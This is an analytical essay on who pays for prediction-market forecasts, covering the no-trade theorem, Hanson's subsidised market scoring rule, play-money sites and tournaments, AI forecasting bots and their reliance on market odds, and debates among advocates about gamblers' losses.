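Suppose Ann and Ben both think at first that an event has a 50% chance, and each then does some private research. Ann offers to buy a contract at 55 cents. Ben has found nothing that changes his mind, so on his own evidence he would expect to gain 5 cents by selling. But Ann probably wouldn't offer 55 cents unless she had found evidence that the contract was worth more, so he should raise his estimate before he answers. If he still agrees to sell, Ann should wonder what he has found.

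The general argument is that Ann and Ben will each agree to trade only if they expect to gain on average across all the situations in which both would go through with it. But every dollar Ann gains is a dollar Ben loses, so their average gains add up to zero and can't both be positive. With a fee or a dislike of risk, they don't trade at all.

The theorem assumes that the traders are rational, all know this about one another, began with the same beliefs, and want only profit. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) calls this an unrealistic limit case, but argues that a market gets closer to it as non-professionals leave. Each remaining trader worries that the others know more, so they trade less and the price gets worse.

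Real traders often overrate themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A retired lawyer who follows politics closely, bets on it every week and loses $300 a year is paying for forecasts, even though he isn't addicted and thinks he is winning. So the markets need people who lose, but they needn't be compulsive gamblers. The share of the money that comes from compulsive gamblers matters a lot morally, but blockchain records can't show it.

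### Savers, gamblers and firms with a risk to cover

Works in Progress sorts traders into savers, who want their wealth to grow; gamblers, who want excitement; and "sharps", who profit from better analysis. Sharps trade where the other two groups have put their money. They also prefer big markets, because a 1% edge on $1 billion is worth $10 million, while a 10% edge on $50 million is worth $5 million.

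Savers stay away because the average return is zero before fees. Some advocates reply that exchanges could pay interest on stakes, or let people bet with shares in an index fund, so that nobody gives up a return while waiting. This would help with distant questions, where traders leave large errors uncorrected because correcting them would tie up their money. It wouldn't attract savers, though, since they can earn the same average return by holding the index fund without betting.

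Gamblers bet mostly on events that will finish soon. In late March 2024, they had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match then in progress at the Napoli Cup, a tournament whose players were all ranked 87th in the world or lower. Even for the 2020 presidential election, 42% of the trading before the vote took place in the last week.

The argument that gamblers' losses are a fair price for public knowledge is weaker when those losses come from sports bets. When a customer loses $100 on football, the money goes to people who are good at predicting football, and none of it pays anyone to study tariffs or flu. The losses fund useful forecasts only if gamblers bet on useful questions or the exchange spends some of its sports fees on such forecasts.

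Firms that want to cover a risk would be much better payers. Suppose a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting a town, and a landlord there spends $12,000 on 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if it does. She loses $2,000 on average, which goes to whoever takes the other side, but the trade can still benefit her because she needs money most after a hurricane. It doesn't require anyone to be foolish or addicted, and the no-trade theorem doesn't apply because she wants protection rather than profit.

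Kalshi used this argument when it asked the CFTC to allow election contracts. The essay in Works in Progress argues, however, that where many firms want to cover a risk, banks have usually already built something better. Kalshi's three most popular contracts in 2024 were all about the Federal Reserve's interest rates, which traders could already bet on through futures. Companies also tend to care less about whether a law passes than about its effect on prices, which they can insure against directly. In her interview with Schwarz, Collier cites the finance columnist Matt Levine's point that many institutions avoid prediction markets because these lack the tools for managing risk that mature markets have.

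The essay is probably right about interest rates but too hasty about other risks. An option on the S&P 500 gives little protection to an importer facing a 145% tariff on one country's goods. A tariff contract fits that risk far better. It is unclear whether importers have bought such contracts in any quantity, and a firm with a large exposure would struggle to cover it in a market with a median volume of $42,000.

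Advocates had mostly blamed regulation for the lack of prediction markets. The essay's best evidence against this explanation comes from Britain, where betting on elections is legal. Betfair, a large British exchange, still had only a few dozen markets outside sport, and the £12 million bet on its American presidential market was about what a single cricket match attracts. The essay predicted that prediction markets would not grow dramatically even if every legal obstacle disappeared.

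Schwarz's essay was badly wrong as a forecast but has done much better as an explanation, because the growth came from sports bettors and the professionals followed them. Trading in the markets that Schwarz counted as useful has slipped since the 2024 election, as the essay's theory would lead you to expect.

### A sponsor who pays for the answer

The remaining payer is someone who wants the forecast. Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule to let a sponsor pay for one, and to deal with two problems of ordinary markets that *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) called "thin market" and "irrational participation". In a thin market, a trader may find nobody to trade with. The irrational participation problem is that people who want only profit have no good reason to bet against each other.

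Under Hanson's rule, traders buy from an automatic market maker that the sponsor funds. Let y and n be the numbers of YES and NO shares it has sold, each paying $1 if that side wins. The market maker keeps track of a total:

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount their purchase adds to C. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. The price of a YES share is e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), so it starts at 50% and rises as people buy YES.

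With b = $1,000, C starts at 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. To move the price to 80%, a trader buys 1,386 YES shares. C rises to $1,609, so the trader pays $916. If the event happens, the shares pay $1,386 and the trader gains $470. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $916. Later traders can push the price further:

| Price moves from | To | YES shares bought | Trader pays | Gain if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
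| 50% | 80% | 1,386 | $916 | $470 |
| 80% | 90% | 811 | $693 | $118 |
| 90% | 99% | 2,398 | $2,303 | $95 |

If the event happens, these gains total $683, all paid by the sponsor. The sponsor can't lose more than $693, however many people trade. At any point, the market maker has collected C minus $693, and it owes y dollars if YES wins. C is always larger than y, so the shortfall can't exceed $693. The same holds for NO.

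The sponsor's average cost is lower. If the true chance is 80%, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% has an 80% chance of gaining $470 and a 20% chance of losing $916, for an average profit of $193. The sponsor pays that $193 for a more accurate forecast. If 50% was already correct, the sponsor pays nothing on average.

The essay in Works in Progress objects that subsidies are expensive because a sponsor has to pay a whole crowd when it could hire one team. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, says that groups cost no more than individuals. He is right about the sponsor's total payment. Each trader earns only for improving on the last price, so the total depends on where the price starts and finishes, and ten traders share what one would have earned. But if ten people each spend a week on research, somebody has to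 pay enough to make those ten weeks worthwhile, and $193 is too little. To offer $10,000 on average for the same correction, the sponsor would have to set b at about $52,000 and risk losing $36,000. The trader would need to put up about $47,500.

Few sponsors have offered to pay for the forecasts. The market price is public, so everyone who finds it useful can wait for somebody else to pay. A company can keep a consultant's report to itself, and the report also includes the reasoning, which a price doesn't. A government has less reason to worry about people who benefit without paying, and the economist Scott Sumner has long wanted one to subsidise a market in futures on total national spending, to guide monetary policy. But a government may well prefer to keep forecasts about wars secret.

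### Why the subsidies drew little trading

Manifold found that subsidizing a market didn't increase activity unless the subsidy made that market one of the best opportunities on the site. Paying to show a question to more people worked better.

A subsidy that raises the reward for a day's work from $5 to $50 still doesn't make the work worth doing. Traders also have to know that the market exists and that its price is wrong, and a subsidy doesn't give them that information.

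Some of the money also goes to people who do no forecasting. Suppose one trader moves the price to 80%, and betting is still open when news breaks that the event has happened. Whoever reads the headline first can push the price to nearly 100% and collect up to $223, almost a third of the sponsor's maximum loss. The sponsor could save that money by closing the market early, but there is no safe closing time for an event that may happen on any day.

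Hanson's design still has a great ethical advantage, because the sponsor has agreed to lose a known amount for something they want. Gamblers can also take part, and anyone who moves the price from 50% to 80% on a hunch can lose $916. A sponsor could prevent this by inviting a limited group of traders and giving them the money to trade with.

### Play money and tournaments

Play money removes financial losses, and in 2022 it did not seem to reduce accuracy much. According to research that Works in Progress cites, the play-money market Manifold, Metaculus and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model all forecast that year's American midterms better than Polymarket and PredictIt. This was only one election, and both real-money markets were restricted at the time. The result shows that play money can produce forecasts as good as those made with small amounts of real money, but it is weak evidence about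 a market with billions of dollars in it.

Metaculus and many individual forecasters beat Manifold, a play-money market, in Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest. Such a market has no professionals to rely on, so its accuracy depends on people who trade because they enjoy it.

Some play-money users may enjoy forecasting too much. At least one regular user has described Manifold as quite addictive, and its rankings and running profit totals work much the same way with points as with dollars. This anecdote can't show how common the problem is. Someone who checks a play-money market forty times a day loses time and sleep, which is a real harm. But they won't lose their rent money, and that is a very large difference for anyone choosing between play-money and real-money markets.

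A forecasting tournament doesn't need anyone to lose, even in points, because all good forecasters can score well. Schwarz told Collier that he thinks Metaculus is more accurate than the markets, but that he can't prove it because its questions are harder. He also said that Metaculus reacts to news much more slowly. Its forecasters get some prize money, a reputation, and sometimes a job at a hedge fund. The site still needs funding, which for years came mostly from the donors whom Abramovitch criticises.

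### AI forecasters

Until recently, good forecasts took so much skilled work that somebody had to pay a lot for them. Alexander thinks this is ending. His July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that guide a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long research process.

He used one of them, made by Schwarz's company FutureSearch, to estimate the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A superforecaster's estimate would normally cost far more than $8, though the similarity of the three answers doesn't show that any of them is right.

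Alexander concluded that the best bots and the best humans were too close to tell apart, with the bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and the humans in everything else. The newest results, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), are similar. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain.

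The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one team's probability for the right answer divided by the other's. A deficit of 0.26 means that when the professionals gave the right answer a 50% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were 20 points behind, which means they typically gave it about 41%.

Metaculus designs these tests carefully. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could talk to one another, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

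de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why he changed his mind after writing a year earlier that AI couldn't compete. In half an hour, he says, an AI can do research that would take him a week, and Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question. He works with Preseen, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the Metaculus scores support him.

### How far the bots depend on market prices

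If AI forecasters work by reading the odds on Polymarket, they can't replace the people whose losses pay for those odds. A second test gives reason to take this concern seriously. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting sites, and for these the forecasters see the site's odds from ten days before their answers are due.

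Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, which the institute had acknowledged, and that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but an outside analysis supports its second objection. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given, and that none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests.

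The institute also ran its own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. These models lacked the research tools of the best systems, so the results probably overstate how much AI depends on market prices. Still, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which a more elaborate system only matched the market on interest-rate decisions and, by its own explanation, had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

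The human superforecasters in the benchmark also saw and used the prices. Of the four sites that supply those questions, only Polymarket runs on real money. The others are Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting programme at the RAND research institute. So even if AI needs a crowd's forecasts to start from, the crowd doesn't always have to include people losing money.

### Whether AI still needs losing bettors

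Schwarz told Collier that the value of prediction markets is falling quickly because people can get a pretty good answer from a chatbot. When asked whether the benefits justified the gambling and insider trading, he said, "I'm not sure if it's worth it now." He sells a rival product, but he could easily have said that the world needs both.

Alexander agrees about accuracy but still wants markets, because he expects different AIs to disagree. One company's model might be biased, or a government might interfere with another. He thinks a market would settle the disagreement, since the best AI would take the others' money and everyone could read the price without choosing a model. His own experience gives him some reason to doubt that people will defer to an AI. Two of these systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. His movement has put a lot of money into such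 a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at.

A public tournament could provide a shared answer too. In the spring, bot makers competed for $50,000 on 297 scored questions, or about $168 a question, and nobody lost money on a bet. Metaculus could publish the median forecast of the best bots as a standing reference. A market would add only the chance for a sceptic to profit by proving the forecast wrong.

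The no-trade theorem applies to AI traders too, so somebody has to pay them. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The money came from Kalshi's other customers, and the founder didn't expect to repeat the gain because his AI had already taken the easy profits. Alexander expects bots to end up competing for money from "dumb sports fans", and warns readers who bet against them that "you will definitely lose". If he is right, AI makes the existing exchanges harder to defend, because ordinary customers will have even less chance of winning.

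Cheap forecasts make Hanson's subsidised market much more practical. The $193 that a trader could expect in the example was poor pay for a week of human research, but it would pay for 24 forecasts at $8 each. Even correcting a price from 50% to about 56% would earn $8 on average. A trader using AI must pay for the research before knowing whether the price is wrong, so some errors would have to be larger to make up for the questions where the AI found none. A sponsor could still have each question seriously researched for a few hundred dollars, with no need for gamblers.

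Nobody knows how much more accurate forecasts can get. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander roughly estimates that when a good market puts the chance of an event at 50%, the best possible AI would on average give 54–62% to what actually happens. Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander extrapolates too readily from recent progress. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%. If Reeves is right and forecasters are already near the limit, bettors' losses can fund little further improvement in accuracy.

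AI doesn't remove the need for good questions. Schwarz says they are one of the main bottlenecks in forecasting, and people at Metaculus have told Collier the same. Alexander hopes that AI will help users write their own questions, with rules that are hard to twist. Whoever pays for the forecasts will have a large influence on which questions get asked, and an exchange that depends on gamblers' fees will keep asking about sports.

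## How advocates weighed benefits against harms

If ordinary bettors' losses pay for the forecasts, advocates of prediction markets need a reason to think those losses acceptable. Some argue that the public gains more than the bettors lose. Others point out that society tolerates the same faults in newspapers and gossip, that adults choose to bet, or that the worst scandals are rare. Critics suspect that people who expect to win their bets accept such reasons too easily.

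### Whether the public gains more than bettors lose

In his FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that prediction markets would add only a little to the harm gambling already did, and were useful enough to be "net positive". This justifies promoting them only if the forecasts are worth a lot, the added harm is small, and a gain to most people can make up for a serious loss to a few.

Nobody had measured what the forecasts were worth. In *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026), Schwarz writes that optimists like him had argued for decades that better markets with more bettors would give everyone more foresight. Their only evidence came from small trials at places such as Google, Microsoft and the CIA. When the big markets arrived, he found few signs that anyone acted on their odds. Alexander's hope was reasonable in 2022, but he did not quantify either the benefit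 or the harm in his FAQ.

The total benefit can also be positive when a few people are ruined. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, each resident has $25,000 in savings. A prediction market opens, and its odds help most residents make slightly better decisions, worth $30 a year to each. Twenty residents bet compulsively and lose $20,000 each to 50 skilled traders.

| Group | People | Change for each | Total in dollars | Total on a log scale |
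|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only read the odds | 9,930 | +$30 | +$297,900 | +11.9 |
| Skilled traders | 50 | +$8,000 | +$400,000 | +13.9 |
| Compulsive bettors | 20 | −$20,000 | −$400,000 | −32.2 |
| Whole town | 10,000 | | +$297,900 | −6.4 |

In dollars, the town is almost $300,000 better off. The compulsive bettors' losses don't affect this total, because the skilled traders win the same amount. If we count this way, any market with useful forecasts shows a net gain however much the bettors lose, unless we add the cost of bankruptcies and broken families.

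The last column uses the natural logarithm of each person's savings, because a dollar matters more to someone with less money. On this scale, losing half your money counts the same whether you started with $1,000 or $1 million. The Manifold user DannyqnOht suggests this as a rough first measure of welfare in *Costs of Gambling VS Benefits of Prediction Markets* (2026). By this measure, one loss of $20,000 outweighs about 1,340 gains of $30, so the town is worse off.

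Another user in that discussion objected that society can't keep accommodating "the bottom 25% of humanity". DannyqnOht replied with a test borrowed from Yudkowsky, asking which society you would pick if you didn't know who you would wake up as. In the imaginary town you would have a 1 in 500 chance of waking up as a compulsive bettor. Many careful people would refuse that risk, even with a 1 in 200 chance of winning $8,000. DannyqnOht accepts that large gains for some people can justify small losses for others, but thinks advocates have to include everyone when they add up the gains and losses.

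The best reply is to limit the losses. "The Promise of Prediction Markets," published in *Science* in 2008, suggested limiting each person's deposits to about $2,000 a year. The compulsive bettors in the town would then lose at most $2,000 each, and the total on the log scale would be positive even if the forecasts worsened until they were worth only $3 to each reader. An advocate can therefore keep the net-benefit argument by giving up unlimited betting, although PredictIt's experience suggests that some pricing errors would last longer under a limit.

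Play money might avoid the losses altogether. Servan-Schreiber (2026) writes in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that he has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, and that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that they work only with real money. If he is right, advocates of real-money markets can count as a benefit only the accuracy that real money adds over play money. Schwarz couldn't measure that difference because the two kinds of market had too few questions in common.

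### Treating markets like newspapers and gossip

In *Treat Info Institutions Alike* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), Hanson argues that betting doesn't need a special justification. He defines "info institutions" as those that collect contributions from many people, combine them into summaries and share these with an audience. His examples include gossip, courts, universities, newspapers, social media and speculative markets. He says these institutions often disparage their competitors, as governments and churches did when they attacked early journalists and as journalists now do when they attack prediction markets.

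Hanson argues that most of the journalists' complaints apply to all these institutions. People can waste time and money on any of them. Money can distort what people contribute, secrets can get out, and some people may change events to make their own claims come true. He therefore wants the same rules for all of them. A government that bans sports betting as wasteful should also ban sports news, and one that protects political speech in newspapers should protect political prediction markets.

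This is a good answer to selective complaints, since anyone who wants to ban election odds because they may discourage voters has to explain why polls should stay. But the argument works only if the institutions share whatever makes the complaint serious. Reading sports news all day wastes a day, while betting all day can also lose someone a month's rent, and the app offers another bet as soon as the last one settles. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias compared betting on an exchange to a day at the racetrack, and noted that newspaper readers pay a set yearly fee and don't expect to profit from it. A betting app is much more dangerous than a sports page by the standards Hanson proposed for deciding which bets to allow.

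Another difference is that prediction markets pay people directly. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Many newspapers refuse to pay sources because payment encourages people to invent stories. A market pays whoever turns out to be right, even someone who tampered with the result, which gives bettors a motive to tamper that readers of a weather column don't have. Heer's *What Is the Truth?* (2026) quotes the critic Geoff Mann's joke about bettors "using a hairdryer on an airport thermometer", which refers to a story about a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris.

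Hanson could reply that these are only differences of degree, since reporters build careers on scoops and social media companies also want people to keep coming back. That is true, but lawmakers could treat the institutions alike by making the rules for social media stricter instead of loosening the rules for betting.

He also says that prediction markets make fewer errors than their rivals, state their claims more clearly and resist manipulation better, so society should tolerate more of their other faults. A reader asked for evidence that they are more accurate, and the post doesn't give any. Other evidence is mixed, since Kalshi forecast inflation well but Polymarket forecast flu badly. Even where the markets are more accurate, accurate odds on a basketball game do little to justify gambling losses, because few people need them.

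### Whether bettors choose their losses

Hanson sees little reason to stop adults from taking bad risks with their own money. This argument is strong when bettors know the odds, can stop when they want to, and risk only their own money.

Compulsive gamblers can't easily stop. An advocate can reply that most bettors don't have this problem, and that a self-exclusion register helps those who do without restricting anyone else. Such a register is consistent with respecting people's choices, because they sign up when they are thinking clearly to protect themselves when they aren't. However, exchanges must then turn away some of their most active customers.

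Misleading advertising is harder to reconcile with consent. In June 2026 Techdirt summarised a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that young influencers hired by Polymarket had faked wins on bets that would have lost. (The *Journal*'s publisher has a deal with Polymarket.) In one video, a college student appeared to win $100,000. In WIRED's *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It* (2026), Schwarz calls the betting apps "straight-up predatory" and says they try to trick people into thinking they won't lose money.

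People who bet because they believe a faked win is real haven't given informed consent. A fair response is to punish false advertising and leave honest exchanges alone. The CFTC's proposal to make exchanges liable for marketing that others do for them would help with this.

But an exchange can also attract overconfident people without making any false claims. Defector's *Prediction Markets Are Betting on a Grim Future* describes a Kalshi commercial, made entirely with AI, that ran during the 2025 NBA Finals. In it, people shouted about what they would bet on, from football and egg prices to alien visits, and the slogan was "The world's gone mad, trade it." Defector thinks the commercial was aimed at social media users who are very sure they can predict the future. Such people may know that most bettors lose and still expect to win.

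Bettors also can't consent for anyone else. Emanuel Fabian received death threats over a bet on the missile he reported near Beit Shemesh, though he had no part in the bet. A gambler's family can lose the rent money without having agreed to the risk.

### Whether the scandals are too rare to matter

In his January 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander included a list of prediction market scandals "under protest". He thinks judging the markets by lurid stories is like judging Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by stories about run-over cats. "What matters is the base rates, the consequences, and the alternatives," he wrote. He expects a few of the thousands of markets that resolve each month to go wrong, and some of the accusations to be false.

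One story on his list supports him well. On 7 January, Kalshi's customers bet on whether a White House press briefing would last more than 65 minutes. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, seemed to end it suddenly after 64 minutes and 24 seconds, and the price of the shorter outcome jumped from 2% to 100%. A viral post persuaded many people that she had bet on it. The commentator Cole pointed out that she could have won only about $4,000, which was hardly worth risking her job for.

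Alexander thought the trader who bet on Google's search rankings must be an insider, but that nobody had a good way to identify them. He suggested that whoever bet on Maduro's capture might just have been lucky. Prosecutors have since charged a Google engineer over the first bet and a soldier over the second, and both men are contesting the charges. The cases show that investigators can identify suspects, but also that a count of proven scandals may be too low for months after the bets.

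The comparison with Waymo also works only if we can count the harms. Researchers can count car crashes and compare the rate per mile with that of human drivers, but an insider's bet may look like any other. Estimates of suspicious trading on Polymarket vary greatly depending on the test used, so nobody knows how common insider trading is.

Very large harms may be too rare to show up in a short record. Suppose the exchanges resolve 72,000 markets in a year without a disaster. The average rate could still be as high as three a year, because at that rate about one year in twenty would pass without any. If a disaster means an official pushed for a war to win a bet, even one every few decades would outweigh thousands of fair rulings on press briefings.

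Alexander's test includes consequences, so it can cover such a case. But he was wrong to answer it mainly by counting markets, because that gives a bet on a briefing the same weight as a bet on a war. His third test, which considers the alternatives, also counts against the exchanges now that tournaments and AI can produce good forecasts without bettors who lose money. The argument that harms are rare doesn't apply to gambling losses, because most people who bet on Polymarket lose money even when everything works as intended.

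### What the advocates could have foreseen

Alexander called the gambling bad and wrote in the same post, "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad." He said that in 2021 he hadn't thought it plausible that a presidential administration would keep the normal restrictions on sports gambling while letting prediction markets offer as much of it as they wanted.

Cullen O'Keefe asked other effective altruists whether any supporter of real-money markets had predicted that thinly disguised sports gambling would quickly dominate them. He stressed that he wasn't trying to score a point. One person who had believed in prediction markets for over a decade said they hadn't predicted it and didn't know anyone who had. The objections they remembered concerned assassination, insider trading and influence on elections. They couldn't recall anyone warning that companies would design the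 markets to prey on people with weak impulse control.

Others in the discussion had expected something similar. One participant said they were fairly sure they had expected it, because British markets were already like that. They had thought the benefits would outweigh the harms, but were now less confident. Another had preferred tournaments like Metaculus partly because they expected public markets in the United States to become predatory. Someone from Manifold said the company had always known how many people bet on sport, and that its 2022 memo to investors named Betfair and DraftKings as the largest available markets.

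People can easily misremember what they expected, so written evidence from the time is more useful. A comment on *Forecasting Newsletter Looking Back at 2021* repeats a complaint by the newsletter's author that markets without a sponsor drift towards "meaningless emotional topics like sports". The 2008 statement in *Science*, which Hanson signed, proposed safeguards for vulnerable customers, so at least some advocates had considered, long before Kalshi opened, how the business might go wrong.

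Alexander's excuse is good as far as the law is concerned. A participant in O'Keefe's discussion agreed that hardly anyone expected prediction markets to become both legal and less restricted than ordinary sportsbooks. For example, customers can use prediction markets at 18, while most states set the age for sportsbooks at 21. But the excuse doesn't explain why he didn't expect sport to dominate a large commercial market. It had already done so in Britain, and he had noted in his own FAQ that sports betting attracted billions of dollars a year.

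Even a 10% chance that real-money markets would become a national sportsbook would have been a good reason for him to propose safeguards. He could have asked for a limit on losses or a ban on sports contracts without giving up any of the forecasts he wanted.

### Whether the FAQ played down the harms

Alexander acknowledged the risks in the FAQ. He told ordinary readers that they would probably lose money and should use play money, and he warned professional traders not to bet more than they could afford to lose. He called part of his answer on insider trading "slightly too rosy". He also said he would be nervous about leaders relying on markets before they fully understood them.

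The FAQ is easier to criticise for what it emphasises. Alexander discusses gambling in three short paragraphs, but spends about a dozen on whether rich people could distort prices. He doesn't estimate how many people might become addicted. He recommends Manifold as "genuinely fun and maybe a little addictive", because a habit would stop readers forgetting about prediction markets, and he hopes that more online communities will "get sucked in". He was treating mild compulsion as an advantage, although the risk was much smaller than that of promoting a sportsbook, because Manifold's users can't lose their savings.

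His advice to ordinary people also fits badly with his plan for restoring public trust. He wanted them to bet with play money, but the plan relied on taking real money from people who believed misinformation, and those are ordinary people.

Alexander seems to have misjudged who would pay for prediction markets. He thought they would most likely become very big through subsidies from people who wanted answers, such as a political party that wanted to know which of its candidates was most likely to win. That made gambling a side issue, which explains his short answer better than indifference does. He was honest about the risks he saw, but he gave too little thought to what would happen if gamblers paid for the markets instead.

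### A community of likely winners

Outside critics see a deeper problem in how rationalists think about people who lose. In *p(doom)*, an essay based on conversations with young traders and forecasters, Knuppel argues that as rationalists try to remove their own errors, they notice everyone else's and come to feel contempt for the less rational. He thinks they like markets partly because markets separate the smart from the stupid and pay the smart.

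Some of what supporters have written fits this description. The Manifold user's remark about "the bottom 25%" is the plainest example. Hanson tells losing bettors that they are the fools at the poker table. Cole, whom Alexander quotes at length, has trouble feeling sorry for people who lost bets when the chief executive of Coinbase read out a list of words. An essay called *Everything is Gambling* warned that if sports bettors kept joining markets full of smart bots, the exchanges would become "a Venmo for the permanent underclass to pay Bay Area rationalists". Venmo is an app for sending money to friends. The essay's author has since disowned it.

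Knuppel's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He paraphrased his interviews, and he takes some of his harshest phrases about fools from Curtis Yarvin, a political writer who attacked Hanson's futarchy and debated him in 2010. At least one person he met, the leader of a university forecasting club who calls himself a rationalist, was losing money on his own bets. Knuppel doesn't want to abolish the markets and says they "add value to our society".

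Other rationalists have sided with the people who lose. Mowshowitz turned against online sports betting because it harmed a minority of customers. DannyqnOht had made good returns on prediction markets but "pretty much decided" that the gains weren't worth the downsides, and didn't want to make any more money that way. The critics are right that the community contains many people who can expect to do better than average, and that some of them dismiss those who can't. That is a good reason to check the community's estimates of the harm carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

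Mann, in the passage that Heer quotes, objects instead that betting encourages passivity, because people put their money down and then wait while "the world happens to us". A bettor can still vote or protest, and Mann gives no evidence in the passage that bettors do so less than others. His criticism is most convincing about someone who follows a war only to see whether a contract will pay.

### What the advocates now defend and what they owe

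The unease was plain in June 2026 at Manifest, the forecasting festival in Berkeley. WIRED reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, which had sponsored earlier festivals, were absent and declined to explain why. Many attendees hadn't heard of Kalshi's new advertisement with the actor Timothée Chalamet. David Bensoussan, who has made $1.6 million from trading, asked what sport had to do with informing the public, but he thought a market could plausibly help an official make a decision about Iran.

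Schwarz told WIRED that the markets would have to deliver much more value to outweigh the harm. He went further with Collier, saying he increasingly thinks the markets are "not worth it" if the aim is just better information. He still hopes that odds in headlines will change how people think, but Collier wondered whether it was good for people to treat the news like a gambling app. Schwarz also said it was still early, since stock markets probably did little good in their first 18 months either. But Polymarket handles about eight times as much trading on useful questions as Kalshi, so progress depends largely on one company, and he expects Polymarket to carry on as before.

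Hanania, in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige*, still sees clear benefits but no longer expects markets to revolutionise the search for knowledge unless accurate forecasts also bring people prestige. Chan-Wei (2026), in *The Pope Tried to Ban Prediction Markets in 1591*, argues that betting exchanges provide public intelligence and that suppressing them is a mistake. His argument is much stronger for bets on wars and elections than for bets on sport.

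The advocates' responsibility for any harm depends partly on how much of it they caused. Shayne Coplan, who founded Polymarket, has said its origins were "deeply intertwined" with his reading of Hanson, and he emailed Hanson in 2019 to say he wanted to bring prediction markets to life. But a trader Knuppel interviewed thought he was the only person at his firm who had heard of Hanson, and DraftKings and the courts would have existed without the advocates' blogs. The advocates gave Polymarket an idea and the industry a respectable argument, but they didn't design the apps or write the rules.

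Hanson and the other scholars who asked for small stakes in 2008 are less to blame than people who promoted real-money markets without safeguards. But it is fair to ask all of them which contracts their arguments still support. Alexander made a start by admitting his part, as did Wolfers, who wrote in Platypus Economics that he had helped build the intellectual case. Schwarz has suggested banning sports gambling and keeping the other markets.

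The exchanges have strong reason to resist because they depend heavily on sport. Advocates have much less reason to, because Schwarz found that growth in sports, cryptocurrency and entertainment betting was not consistently increasing trading in the useful markets.
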